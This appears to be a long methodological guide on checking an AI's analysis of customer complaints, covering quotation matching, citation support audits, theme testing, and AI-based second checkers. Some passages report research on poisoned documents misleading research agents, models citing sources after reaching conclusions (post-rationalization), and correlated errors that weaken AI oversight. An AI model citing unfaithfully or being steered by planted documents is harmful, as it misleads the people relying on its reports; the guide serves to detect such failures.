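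Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions involving material that AI fabricated. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published the article, has a free tool for looking up legal citations. Hicks points out that the tool can show that a case exists but not that it supports the lawyer's point.

The program then searches the complaint that the AI cited for each quotation. Searching the whole corpus isn't enough, because a phrase such as "charged me twice" could appear in thousands of complaints. Numbers are even harder to check, because the same number can refer to different things. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents, whose result files often contain the same value for many different quantities. If the AI reports a £45 refund, the program may find "£45" in the right complaint,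 but as the amount of a late fee.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions, gave them sections of four medical guidelines, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Their program accepted quotations that matched the source character for character, differed only in formatting, or replaced some words in the middle with an ellipsis. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 45% of quotations matched exactly and another 24% differed only in formatting, so accepting only exact matches would have rejected many sound quotations. Ellipses are riskier because the missing words may include "not", so a person should read what each one replaces.

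Models vary widely in how often they quote text exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models on extracting parents' words from ten interviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the transcript in 95% of its quotations, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 41%. Ignoring punctuation raised Gemini's share to 59%. Training another model for the task raised its share from 25% to 81%. A quotation that doesn't match may be a translation or a tidied-up sentence, but the company shouldn't print it in quotation marks until someone has restored the customer's own words.

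The company still needs this program even if another AI judges the citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could spot legal citations that pointed to the wrong page. GPT-5 wrongly accepted some pages that merely covered the same topic. Some of the hard cases it missed contained a quotation, and in 92% of those the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a simple text search would have caught the error.

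### Whether the passage supports the sentence

A quotation can be exact and still not fully support the claim it is attached to. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 attached matching quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For example, one claim was that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the quotation covered only the aspirin, not the 12 weeks.

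Most of the shortfalls were additions like this one. In others, the model exaggerated the strength of a recommendation, widened the group it applied to, or turned an association into a cause. An AI can make the same errors with customer complaints. Suppose a customer writes "you took the March payment twice", and the AI cites this to support the claim "The app update caused double charges for customers in March". The AI has turned one customer into many and added a cause, the app update.

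A weak quotation doesn't prove that the claim is false. Zhang and colleagues had an AI look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that each model had read. The evidence it found raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support to 85.1%. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied deep-research systems, in which several agents search the web and write a long report with citations. In one of these systems, AI-Q, the coordinating agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of its errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes.

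So the company should look for better evidence before it deletes an unsupported sentence. It can also tell the AI from the start that quotations must support every point in a sentence. That instruction improved support for most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, though it didn't close the gap.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarise the support checks for a whole report. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. If two citations each support only part of a statement but together support all of it, both count towards precision. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced this rule to avoid penalising systems for combining sources.

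Suppose ten sentences of the AI's report have 12 citations between them:

| Sentences | Citations | What the citations support | Sentences with full support | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Each supports its whole sentence | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | Each supports a different half | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | All three support only the first half | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Nothing in the sentence | 0 | 0 |
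| 1 | 0 | No citation | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | **12** | | **7** | **8** |

Citation recall is 7/10, or 70%, and citation precision is 8/12, or 67%. Both matter, because an AI could raise its recall by citing hundreds of complaints for every sentence, but that would sharply lower its precision.

Unlike the recall of the labels, citation recall doesn't show what the AI missed. Both measures also give every sentence equal weight, so the managers should check which three sentences failed. If one of them is "Anger at the new app explains the rise", the report is less reliable than they would think from the 70%.

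For the sentence "12% of complaints concern billing errors", the AI should cite the saved labels and the program that counted them, not individual complaints.

### Audits of cited answers

Liu and colleagues used these measures in 2023 to audit four search engines that wrote their answers with AI. They asked each one 1,450 questions and had people check the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The answers that people found more helpful often had less accurate citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian et al. (2024) describe ALCE as the first benchmark for evaluating models' citations automatically.

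Current systems mostly cite real pages, but the pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models wrote research reports in answer to 130 questions. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited pages supported the stated facts only 39% to 77% of the time. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 lowered the share of citations that supported the facts from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all the links still led to relevant pages.

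The largest of these audits, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), collected answers from ten models to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. An AI judged 761,495 citations and found that 30.6% misrepresented their source. Errors add up over a long answer. Claude Sonnet misrepresented the source in 13.1% of its citations, but 62.9% of its answers had at least one such citation. Seo and colleagues could retrieve the source for only 63% of citations, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

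The error rates in these audits differ partly because they count different things as errors.

| Audit | Material | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers | The paper does not support the claim at all | 16% |
| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 web citations | The answer misrepresents the page | 31% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports on 130 questions | The page contradicts or lacks the facts, or the judge is unsure | 23–61%, leading developers' models |
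| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to 222 clinical questions | No matching quotations that cover the whole claim | 22–87% |

Jeong's rate is the lowest, but only 37% of the papers fully supported the claim, so the rate would be much higher under a stricter rule. In one failure, a model gave a roughly correct figure for a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

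Other tests have had better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. But on another set of 100 tasks, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These rates vary too much for the company to assume that any of them applies to its own report, so it has to check the report's citations, or a random sample if there are too many.

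### What automatic support checkers achieve

An AI can make a first pass through the citations. ALCE used a model that judges whether one text follows from another. The model agreed with people on 85.1% of judgments about citation recall and 77.6% about citation precision, but it could not detect partial support. It caught about 82% of the statements whose citations were insufficient. If 60 sentences in a long report lacked full support, a checker with that detection rate would find about 49 and miss about 11.

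Newer checkers can do well when they compare one claim with a short quotation. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 examples without seeing the AI judge's answers. The judge's answers matched each person's labels (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) about as closely as the two people's labels matched each other (0.85), although both people had helped write the paper.

Jeong's AI judge had a harder task, comparing claims with the titles and abstracts of scientific papers. It found an error rate of 15.9%, while a second AI found 10.6%, though the two agreed fairly well on individual citations (0.76). Agreement with a small human spot check was only 0.29 to 0.51. The human checkers, who were not medical experts, flagged fewer citations as wrong. These figures don't show who was right, and two AIs may make the same errors.

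The company can therefore use an AI checker to decide what people read first. People should read every citation the checker rejects and a random sample of those it accepts.

### Context that reverses the meaning

An AI can quote a complaint exactly and still misrepresent it. If a customer writes, "I thought you had charged me twice, but the second payment was my brother's," the AI could quote "you had charged me twice" as evidence of a double charge. Only someone who reads the whole complaint would notice the error. That takes about a minute for a complaint, but much longer for a long report or log, where a correction may come many pages later.

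The correction may also be in a different document. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes rely on court decisions that other courts have set aside. Similarly, a customer may write again to withdraw a complaint, so the person checking should read the customer's later messages.

This kind of error may be less common than a plain lack of support. Seo and colleagues used a five-point scale that allowed for claims that had lost an important qualifier or reversed the source's meaning. Most citations gave either full support or none. But an AI made these judgments, and a subtle reversal is easy to miss.

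### Citations added after the answer

A cited document can support a claim even if the model never used it to reach the claim. Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources. A model that writes its answer and citations together can also answer from memory and then pick a document that seems to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this "post-rationalization" and defines a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it.

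Researchers tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions from supplied documents, for post-rationalization, which is settling on an answer first and then finding a source to cite for it. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to a document other than the one cited, and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so if the model cited the altered document for it, the model was probably just matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when it was one the model had considered relevant but had not cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

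Wallat and colleagues describe this evidence as limited. They tested one model, which is now old, and assumed that the added phrase did not change how the model reached its answer. A document on the right subject might also look like better evidence once it contains the phrase.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the AI found a citation before or after it reached its conclusion. If it states that some customers were charged twice and cites a genuine complaint about it, the claim is sound either way. The order matters when managers treat the citations as a record of how the AI reached its conclusion. Suppose the AI decided that the app explains the rise and then found 40 complaints that fit. All 40 can pass the checks so far, but they don't show that the AI considered any complaints that point to a price change.

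If ten of the 40 complaints turn out to be fake, deleting their citations from the report doesn't remove whatever influence they had on the conclusion. The company would have to take the fake complaints out of the corpus and run the analysis again.

### When the source itself is wrong

Even an accurate citation passes on any error in its source. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested how easily false documents mislead research agents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026). For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had an AI write convincing documents that supported it. They then added some of these documents to what the agents could find.

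Without the false documents, none of the agents' reports adopted the false conclusions. With one false document per task, an average of 54.7% of reports did, across two open-source research systems that each ran on three models. Adding more false documents made little difference to these systems, but for Google's Gemini Deep Research the share rose from 27% with one false document to 54% with three. Documents in the style of research papers misled the open-source systems more often than social media posts did (61% against 38%).

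The models could recognise the false documents when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools all judged misleading, and three of those models also ran the research agents. Telling one of the open-source systems to verify its evidence and having another agent check the finished report cut the adoption rate from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model. These rates measure how the agents handle false documents designed to convince them, not how often they meet such documents in ordinary work.

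Some complaints in the company's corpus may be mistaken or fake. Before the managers repeat the claim that the app charged customers twice, someone should check the payment records. One internal memo that blames the app could be more misleading than many complaints, because it looks authoritative.

### How people check answers in practice

*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) reports a study of 16 academics who were observed thinking aloud as they used chatbots for their own research. Most used tools based on GPT-4o, which is now old. They tended to check an answer when it conflicted with what they knew, made a bold claim without a reference or did not sound like the source. People who know little about a subject notice fewer of these signs, and some participants accepted unfamiliar material because it seemed plausible.

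Several participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further, in at least one case because the error seemed unimportant. Participants commonly opened the source and searched for a phrase, but this often failed when the chatbot had reworded the text. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then found "mind perception".

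The same participant checked a quotation because earlier ones had been wrong, and found that its two halves came from separate sentences in one paragraph. The participant accepted it and did not check the next two quotations. A program that matches quotations against the source text would have flagged the joined quotation and checked the other two.

The company can have a program test every quotation and randomly choose which sentences people check for support, so the choice doesn't depend on suspicion. People can still look into anything else that seems odd, but they should record those checks separately.

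### Whether the quotations are typical

Quotations can pass all of these checks and still misrepresent the complaints as a whole. The AI's five quotations might all come from customers who lost hundreds of pounds, while most billing complaints are about small late fees. The managers can check for this by comparing the quotations with the 45 billing complaints that people found in the random sample of 500. If they want typical quotations, they can quote from five of those 45, chosen at random.

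Quotations chosen by an AI are also almost no evidence of how common something is. If 12% of complaints concern billing errors, the chance that five complaints drawn at random would all concern them is about 1 in 40,000, so drawing five would be strong evidence that the true share is much higher. But an AI that searches for billing errors can find five whenever five exist. Five accurate quotations are therefore compatible with a share of 12%, a share of 1%, or no other billing complaints in the data at all.

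## Testing themes, trends and explanations the AI proposes

"Anger at the new app explains the rise" is harder to check than the 12% figure because nobody decided beforehand what the AI should look for. The company had a codebook for billing errors, so people could label complaints under it. But the AI chose this explanation from thousands of possible patterns, and a model asked for patterns will nearly always supply some. It would probably explain even a rise that never happened. In the spot check, people found 9% in both years, so there was no rise to explain. From here on, we assume they instead confirmed a rise from 8% to 12%.

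A sensible list of themes doesn't show that the AI read the documents, because it may have guessed them. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (*Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, 2025) asked GPT-4 to name the topics of a collection of US congressional bills without showing it any of them. More than 95% of the topics it named were on the list that people had made from the bills. When they repeated the test with a collection of invented science fiction stories, none of the topics it named were on the list. The company can copy this control by asking the AI what customers probably complain about before showing it any complaints. If "anger at the app" is on that list, its appearance in the final report is weaker evidence that the AI found it in the complaints.

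### Turning a theme into a yes-or-no question

No single complaint can show that the app explains the rise, so the company has to restate the theme as a question that someone can answer about one complaint, such as "Does the customer express anger at the new app?" It then compares how often the answer is yes in billing complaints and in other complaints. The theme could fail this test, since plenty of customers will be angry that the app crashes or loses their password. Comparing this year's complaints with last year's would be useless, because nobody could have been angry at the app before it existed.

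In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had a model read samples from two collections and propose differences in this form, such as "is military-related". Another model then checked how often each description held in a larger sample. In a follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also told the model what the user wanted to learn, which raised the share of relevant proposals from 52% to 79%. Relevance needs its own check because some true differences are useless. For example, billing complaints surely mention payments more often than other complaints do, but the managers already knew that.

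### Finding themes in one half and testing them in the other

A program splits the 200,000 complaints at random into two halves, keeping each customer's complaints together. The AI sees only the first half and proposes, say, 40 themes that might distinguish billing complaints from the rest. The company writes each theme as a question, fixes the wording, and tests the questions on the second half. Any large set of complaints contains some chance patterns, and an AI that searches for differences will pick them up, but they are unlikely to recur in complaints it hasn't seen.

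Suppose people read 400 billing complaints and 400 others, drawn at random from the second half, and get these results for two of the themes:

| Theme | Billing complaints | Other complaints | Chance of so large a gap if the groups did not differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at the new app | 120 (30%) | 60 (15%) | Under 1 in a million |
| A long wait on the phone | 68 (17%) | 48 (12%) | 4.5% |

Both gaps pass the usual 5% threshold. But if none of the 40 themes had a real gap, about two would still pass by luck, and the chance of at least one passing would be 87% if the tests were independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of themes tested, which gives a threshold of 0.125%. The gap for the app still passes at that level, but the gap for the phone wait does not.

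The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false themes among those the company keeps, for example to 10%. The company ranks the themes from the smallest chance to the largest and keeps every theme up to the last one whose chance is no more than its rank × 10% / 40. The phone wait would pass if at least 17 other themes had smaller chances, because the limit at rank 18 is 4.5%. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues more generally for pairing methods that generate very many hypotheses with tests designed to handle that many.

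The correction for multiple testing has to cover every theme tested on the second half of the data, including those that failed. Themes the AI dropped after checking only the first half don't count. Rewording a question after seeing its result counts as another test.

This test also misses false trends that come from label errors, which will appear in both halves because both went through the same labelling.

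### Running the analysis on shuffled groups

The managers can test the whole procedure by having a program shuffle the labels "billing" and "other" among the complaints, then asking the AI to look for differences again with the same prompt. To test a trend, the program shuffles the dates instead. After shuffling, the groups differ only by chance, so whatever the AI finds is noise. If it returns 40 themes as confidently as before, the managers will know that its confidence is poor evidence that a theme is real.

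The company then puts the shuffled themes through the same test. If 12 themes from the real run pass at the 5% level, and an average of two pass in the shuffled runs, roughly ten of the 12 are probably real. The chance of the real run producing more passes than each of 19 shuffled runs by luck is 1 in 20.

### What tests on unseen texts have found

Zhong and colleagues ran their 2023 system on 675 pairs of collections, such as reviews of two airlines, and it produced 3,296 differences that passed the model's own check. Having people test them all would have cost too much, so the researchers picked 21 and paid people to judge texts from the half of each collection that the system hadn't seen. Thirteen differences remained statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 10%. One was that passengers of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary complained more often about legroom. The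 researchers had chosen the 21 partly because they seemed likely to pass, so the other 3,275 would probably have passed less often.

The model also overestimated all five of the differences that the paper describes in detail. For legroom, it estimated a gap of 38 percentage points, while people's judgments gave 16. Finding a somewhat smaller gap on checking is normal, because the model measured each gap in the same half of the data where it had found the pattern, but wrong labels may also account for some of the drop.

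Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, leave less of the search to a language model. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each text by a few active features out of a large set. They then use ordinary statistics to pick the features that best predict an outcome, such as a restaurant's rating, and a language model puts each of those features into words. Across three collections, 45 of 60 themes were significant on unseen texts after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 20 to 24 for three rival methods. On news headlines, 15 of 20 were significant, compared with 3 of 20 for a method that prompts a model directly with examples. However, GPT-4o-mini labelled the unseen texts, so there was no human check like Zhong's.

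A theme can pass such a test and still matter little. Each of the 15 headline themes alone scored between 0.51 and 0.58 at predicting which headline would get more clicks, where guessing scores 0.5. If the AI labelled the entire second half of the company's data, a gap of one percentage point could pass the usual 5% significance threshold, so the company should report the size of every gap.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. That suggests using sparse autoencoders to propose themes and ordinary labels to count how often each theme appears.

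### From "mentions the app" to "caused the rise"

Suppose that billing complaints really do express anger at the app twice as often as others. The app may still have caused none of them. Customers may be angry at the app because that is where they saw a bill that was already wrong. Or something else may affect app users more than other customers, such as a price rise on the plans they tend to have:

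| Share of complaints that concern billing | App users | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with a price rise | 20% | 20% |
| Plans without one | 6% | 6% |
| All plans | 17% | 9% |

The app makes no difference on either kind of plan. App users look worse overall only because 80% of their complaints come from plans with a price rise, compared with 20% of other customers' complaints.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives a real example. Talk of national parks helps predict which party a member of Congress belongs to, but the reason is that some states have more public land than others. The paper's method looks for differences within groups that the researcher names, such as speeches on the same kind of subject. Xu, Liu and Ai stress that the method doesn't establish that a difference is causal,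 and that it can't correct for anything the researcher left out. The company, for example, can compare customers on the same plan only if someone thinks of the price rise.

Arithmetic can also show that an explanation is too small to account for a trend. At 12%, there are 24,000 billing complaints, about 8,000 more than if the share had stayed at 8%. If 30% of the 24,000 express anger at the app, that is 7,200 complaints. Even if the app had caused all of them, it would not account for the whole rise, unless it also caused complaints from customers who don't mention it.

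To test the explanation further, the company needs evidence from outside the complaints. Its payment records should show whether double charges were really more common among customers who paid through the app. If the app caused the problem and was released in some regions earlier than others, billing complaints per thousand customers should have risen first in those regions. Randomizing the order of release would provide even stronger evidence. The headlines Movva and colleagues studied came from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same article. A difference in clicks could therefore be attributed to the headline, though not necessarily to any one feature of it.

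### Invented corpora with known answers

Nobody knows every true theme in a real corpus, so researchers measure how many themes a method finds by building corpora whose make-up they know. This tests the search for patterns much as planted complaints test the search for single documents.

Zhong and colleagues had a model write 300 pairs of text collections, each pair with one difference relevant to the user's goal and another that was an obvious distraction. For example, a user might ask how the topics differ when one collection is mostly about sport and entirely in English, and the other is mostly about art and entirely in French. GPT-4 named the right difference in 8% of pairs when the system picked one of its proposals at random, and in 27% when the system first tested the proposals on the texts and picked the best. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same testing also tripled an even older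 model's score, from 4% to 12%.

Invented texts may be tidier than real ones, so Movva and colleagues used real texts with an invented outcome. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then tested whether the method could identify those topics. It identified two exactly, but its descriptions of the other three were too narrow or too broad, such as New York highways instead of roads across the Northeast.

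A score on a test like this needs a baseline. Xu and colleagues arranged bill summaries into groups with known differences and scored each description 1 if it matched a true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was neither. As a control, they split 20 texts arbitrarily and had a model describe the "difference" between the halves. Those descriptions scored between 0.28 and 0.42, so a score of 0.4 may mean that a method has found nothing. A model that saw correctly grouped texts and was simply asked what distinguished them scored lower than the control in three of four tests.

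The company can build its own test from one month of complaints. A program splits them at random into two piles, then moves complaints about late engineers between the piles until they make up 10% of one and 5% of the other. If the AI can't identify that difference, its failure to report other changes of that size is only weak evidence that there were none.

### Clio and its 94%

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and sorts the groups into broader categories. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how they checked the system.

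To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning. Claude divided these into narrower subjects and wrote requests on each in 15 languages, varying the length and tone. It then continued the conversations as if with real users, producing 19,476 in total. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing, and was about as accurate in every language. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as making drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, both in writing the conversations and in analysing them, and partly to overlapping categories.

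But Clio formed only the small groups itself. It then received the list of the 20 true categories and matched each group to one. The 94% therefore shows that Clio can sort conversations into the right categories, but doesn't show that it would have come up with them. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without the list, but judged those results only qualitatively. Claude wrote the conversations it later sorted, and each was about one subject, which may have made them easier to sort than real ones.

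Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio on real conversations one stage at a time. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Summaries that were wrong typically left out some of the requests in a long conversation about several subjects, an error that the invented conversations would rarely cause. Reviewers also found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't belong there. Neither figure measures how many patterns Clio missed, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

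Anthropic treats Clio's groups as leads to investigate. One group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff checked the account records, found that the accounts were working together, and banned them. Payment records could settle the question about the app in the same way.

### What people learn from AI-made topics

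People can learn little from a list of themes even when it is accurate. Li and colleagues tested this by having 120 people answer questions about a collection before and after exploring it with one of four tools. LDA, an older statistical method, produces lists of words that tend to occur together. TopicGPT and LLooM use language models to write the topics. With BASS, people approved or rewrote topics that a model suggested for about 50 documents, and software applied those topics to the remaining documents. Half the participants worked on the congressional bills and half on 2,000 summaries of science fiction stories that a model had written around 16 themes.

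People gave better answers after using any of the tools, and automatic scores showed little difference between the tools. Everyone could also search the documents the second time, so the topics may not explain all of the improvement. Other people compared pairs of answers without knowing which tools had been used. They most often preferred answers from BASS. On the bills, they also preferred answers from the two automatic AI tools to those from LDA.

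TopicGPT did badly on the stories, producing only one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. On a collection of mathematics problems, it invented a topic about agriculture. LLooM put a document about Medicaid, a US health programme, under environmental protection. The models in these tools are now old, but overly broad themes and misplaced documents are easy to check for. A theme such as "service problems" that fits most complaints is too broad to help the managers, and reading 20 random complaints under each theme will show how many don't belong.

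People can also repeat a topic's description without understanding it. In the test on bills, 13% of TopicGPT's users copied its descriptions word for word into their answers, which made the answers more alike. So if three managers describe the complaints the same way after reading the AI's report, they may just be quoting it.

### Findings that become tests

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web pages for training language models. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, could count anything in the corpus of 26.5 million documents but could read at most 300 of them per run. Its instructions didn't say what kinds of defect to expect. For each finding, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, so that a program could check the finding. One rule selected pages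 on two domains of a free hosting service, Firebase, and led to a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million documents, 5.3% of the corpus.

Three runs produced seven findings. A native speaker then labelled random documents from each finding, mixed with ordinary documents, without being told where any of them came from. For six findings, 53% to 100% of the documents were defective, compared with 8% of the ordinary documents. For the seventh, supposedly a network of machine-translated sites, only one document in 14 was defective. The agent had recorded this finding in the same form as the other six, with a description, a rule, an exact count and an estimate of the rule's precision.

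Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model four fixed samples of 300 documents, with no tools, and one sample worked better than the agent for finding defects. That sample contained documents that the language-detection software was unsure were Slovak. It led to four rules that the native speaker's labels supported, compared with two or three per agent run, at less than half the cost. The other three samples led to two each. The agent read fewer than 200 documents per run, and it measured how common each defect was across the whole corpus, which the model couldn't do from a sample.

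The rules run without a model and together check all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds, partly because they use information that earlier software had recorded, such as each page's address and profanity count. On 28,720 documents that the agent had never touched, each rule selected nearly the same share as before. However, the labels came from one person, and they don't show how many defects the rules miss.

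The company could do the same with a theme that passes its tests. Each month, a program could count the complaints that contain both "app" and "charged twice" and alert someone if their share doubles. Customers' wording will change, so people should read a few dozen of the matching complaints, and some that don't match, before they trust the count for another year.

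## Having a second AI check the first

People at the company can read a few hundred complaints closely, but a second AI can read all 200,000. Assume for now that the first AI, the analyst, makes mistakes without trying to hide them. An analyst that might mislead its checkers calls for other methods. The company can set up the second reading in several ways:

| Second reading | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
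|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, run again | Labels that change by chance | Repeats the mistakes the model makes every time |
| Same model, different prompt | Labels that depend on how the question is worded | Repeats mistakes that don't come from the wording |
| Another company's model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Misses the mistakes that both models make |
| A judge that sees the analyst's label and says whether it is right | Labels with weak reasons or quotations | Tends to go along with the label |
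| A critic that looks only for faults | Specific errors, with reasons that people can check | Finds faults that aren't there |

Running the analyst again tests only how stable its labels are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges. Two judges already used in production repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

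Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of the complaints. If their errors are independent, both models mislabel 1% of the complaints (10% of 10%). If the second model shares half of the first one's errors, both mislabel 5%. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so the company can't find these errors by looking for disagreements.

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
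|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

In a corpus of 200,000, 2,000 errors would go undetected if the two models err independently, and 10,000 if they tend to make the same errors. The models also agree more often when they share errors (90% of the time, against 82%), so a high rate of agreement can be a sign of a poor check.

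Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Independent errors have a correlation of 0, and the half-shared errors in the table have a correlation of 0.44. The share of complaints that both models get wrong cannot exceed the lower of their two error rates. If the second model errs on 2% of complaints, both can be wrong on at most 2%, however alike the models are.

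### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. In a task closer to labelling, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because one odd rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

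*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for those models' accuracy. A better analyst and a better checker should therefore make fewer mistakes, but may share more of the mistakes that remain.

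Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, close to the half-shared example. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, and in every test the best single model did about as well as the majority vote or better. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs used, so the overlap may be smaller on clearer questions. But voting also did worse than the best single model on a test of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%.

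Comparing models two at a time can also underestimate how often every model in a large panel fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs, although that 5.2% was only 17 problems.

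Choosing a checker from a different developer may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o checked its own labels for about 50,000 images and raised 2,805 false alarms, while the best checker among the other models raised 2,692. The company should therefore pick the second model mainly for its accuracy on complaints.

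### Reading where the models disagree

Disagreements are still a good place to look for errors, as long as people read some of the agreements too. Go back to the spot check in which people found billing errors in 9% of complaints and the AI had reported 12%. Suppose another company's model labels every complaint under the same codebook, without seeing the first set of labels. A program finds that the two models disagree on 12,000 complaints. People then read random samples from both groups, with all the AI labels hidden:

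| | Complaints | Read by people | First AI wrongly said yes | First AI wrongly said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 12,000 | 300 | 125 | 25 |
| Models agree | 188,000 | 200 | 3 | 1 |

Each disagreement that people read stands for 40 complaints, and each agreement stands for 940. The first AI therefore wrongly flagged about 7,820 complaints (125 × 40 + 3 × 940) and missed about 1,940 (25 × 40 + 1 × 940). The corrected total is 18,120 (24,000 − 7,820 + 1,940), or 9.1% of the corpus.

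The weights matter a great deal because the first AI was wrong on 154 of the 500 complaints that people read, or 31%, but on only about 5% of the whole corpus. If the company had trusted every agreement and corrected only the disagreements, it would have arrived at 10%.

This estimate has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, no better than a plain random sample of 500 would give. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the four errors among the agreements, because each represents many complaints. Reading 100 disagreements and 400 agreements instead would cut the margin to about 1.5 points. The company should therefore read mostly disagreements if it wants to learn what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, and mostly agreements if it wants a more precise total.

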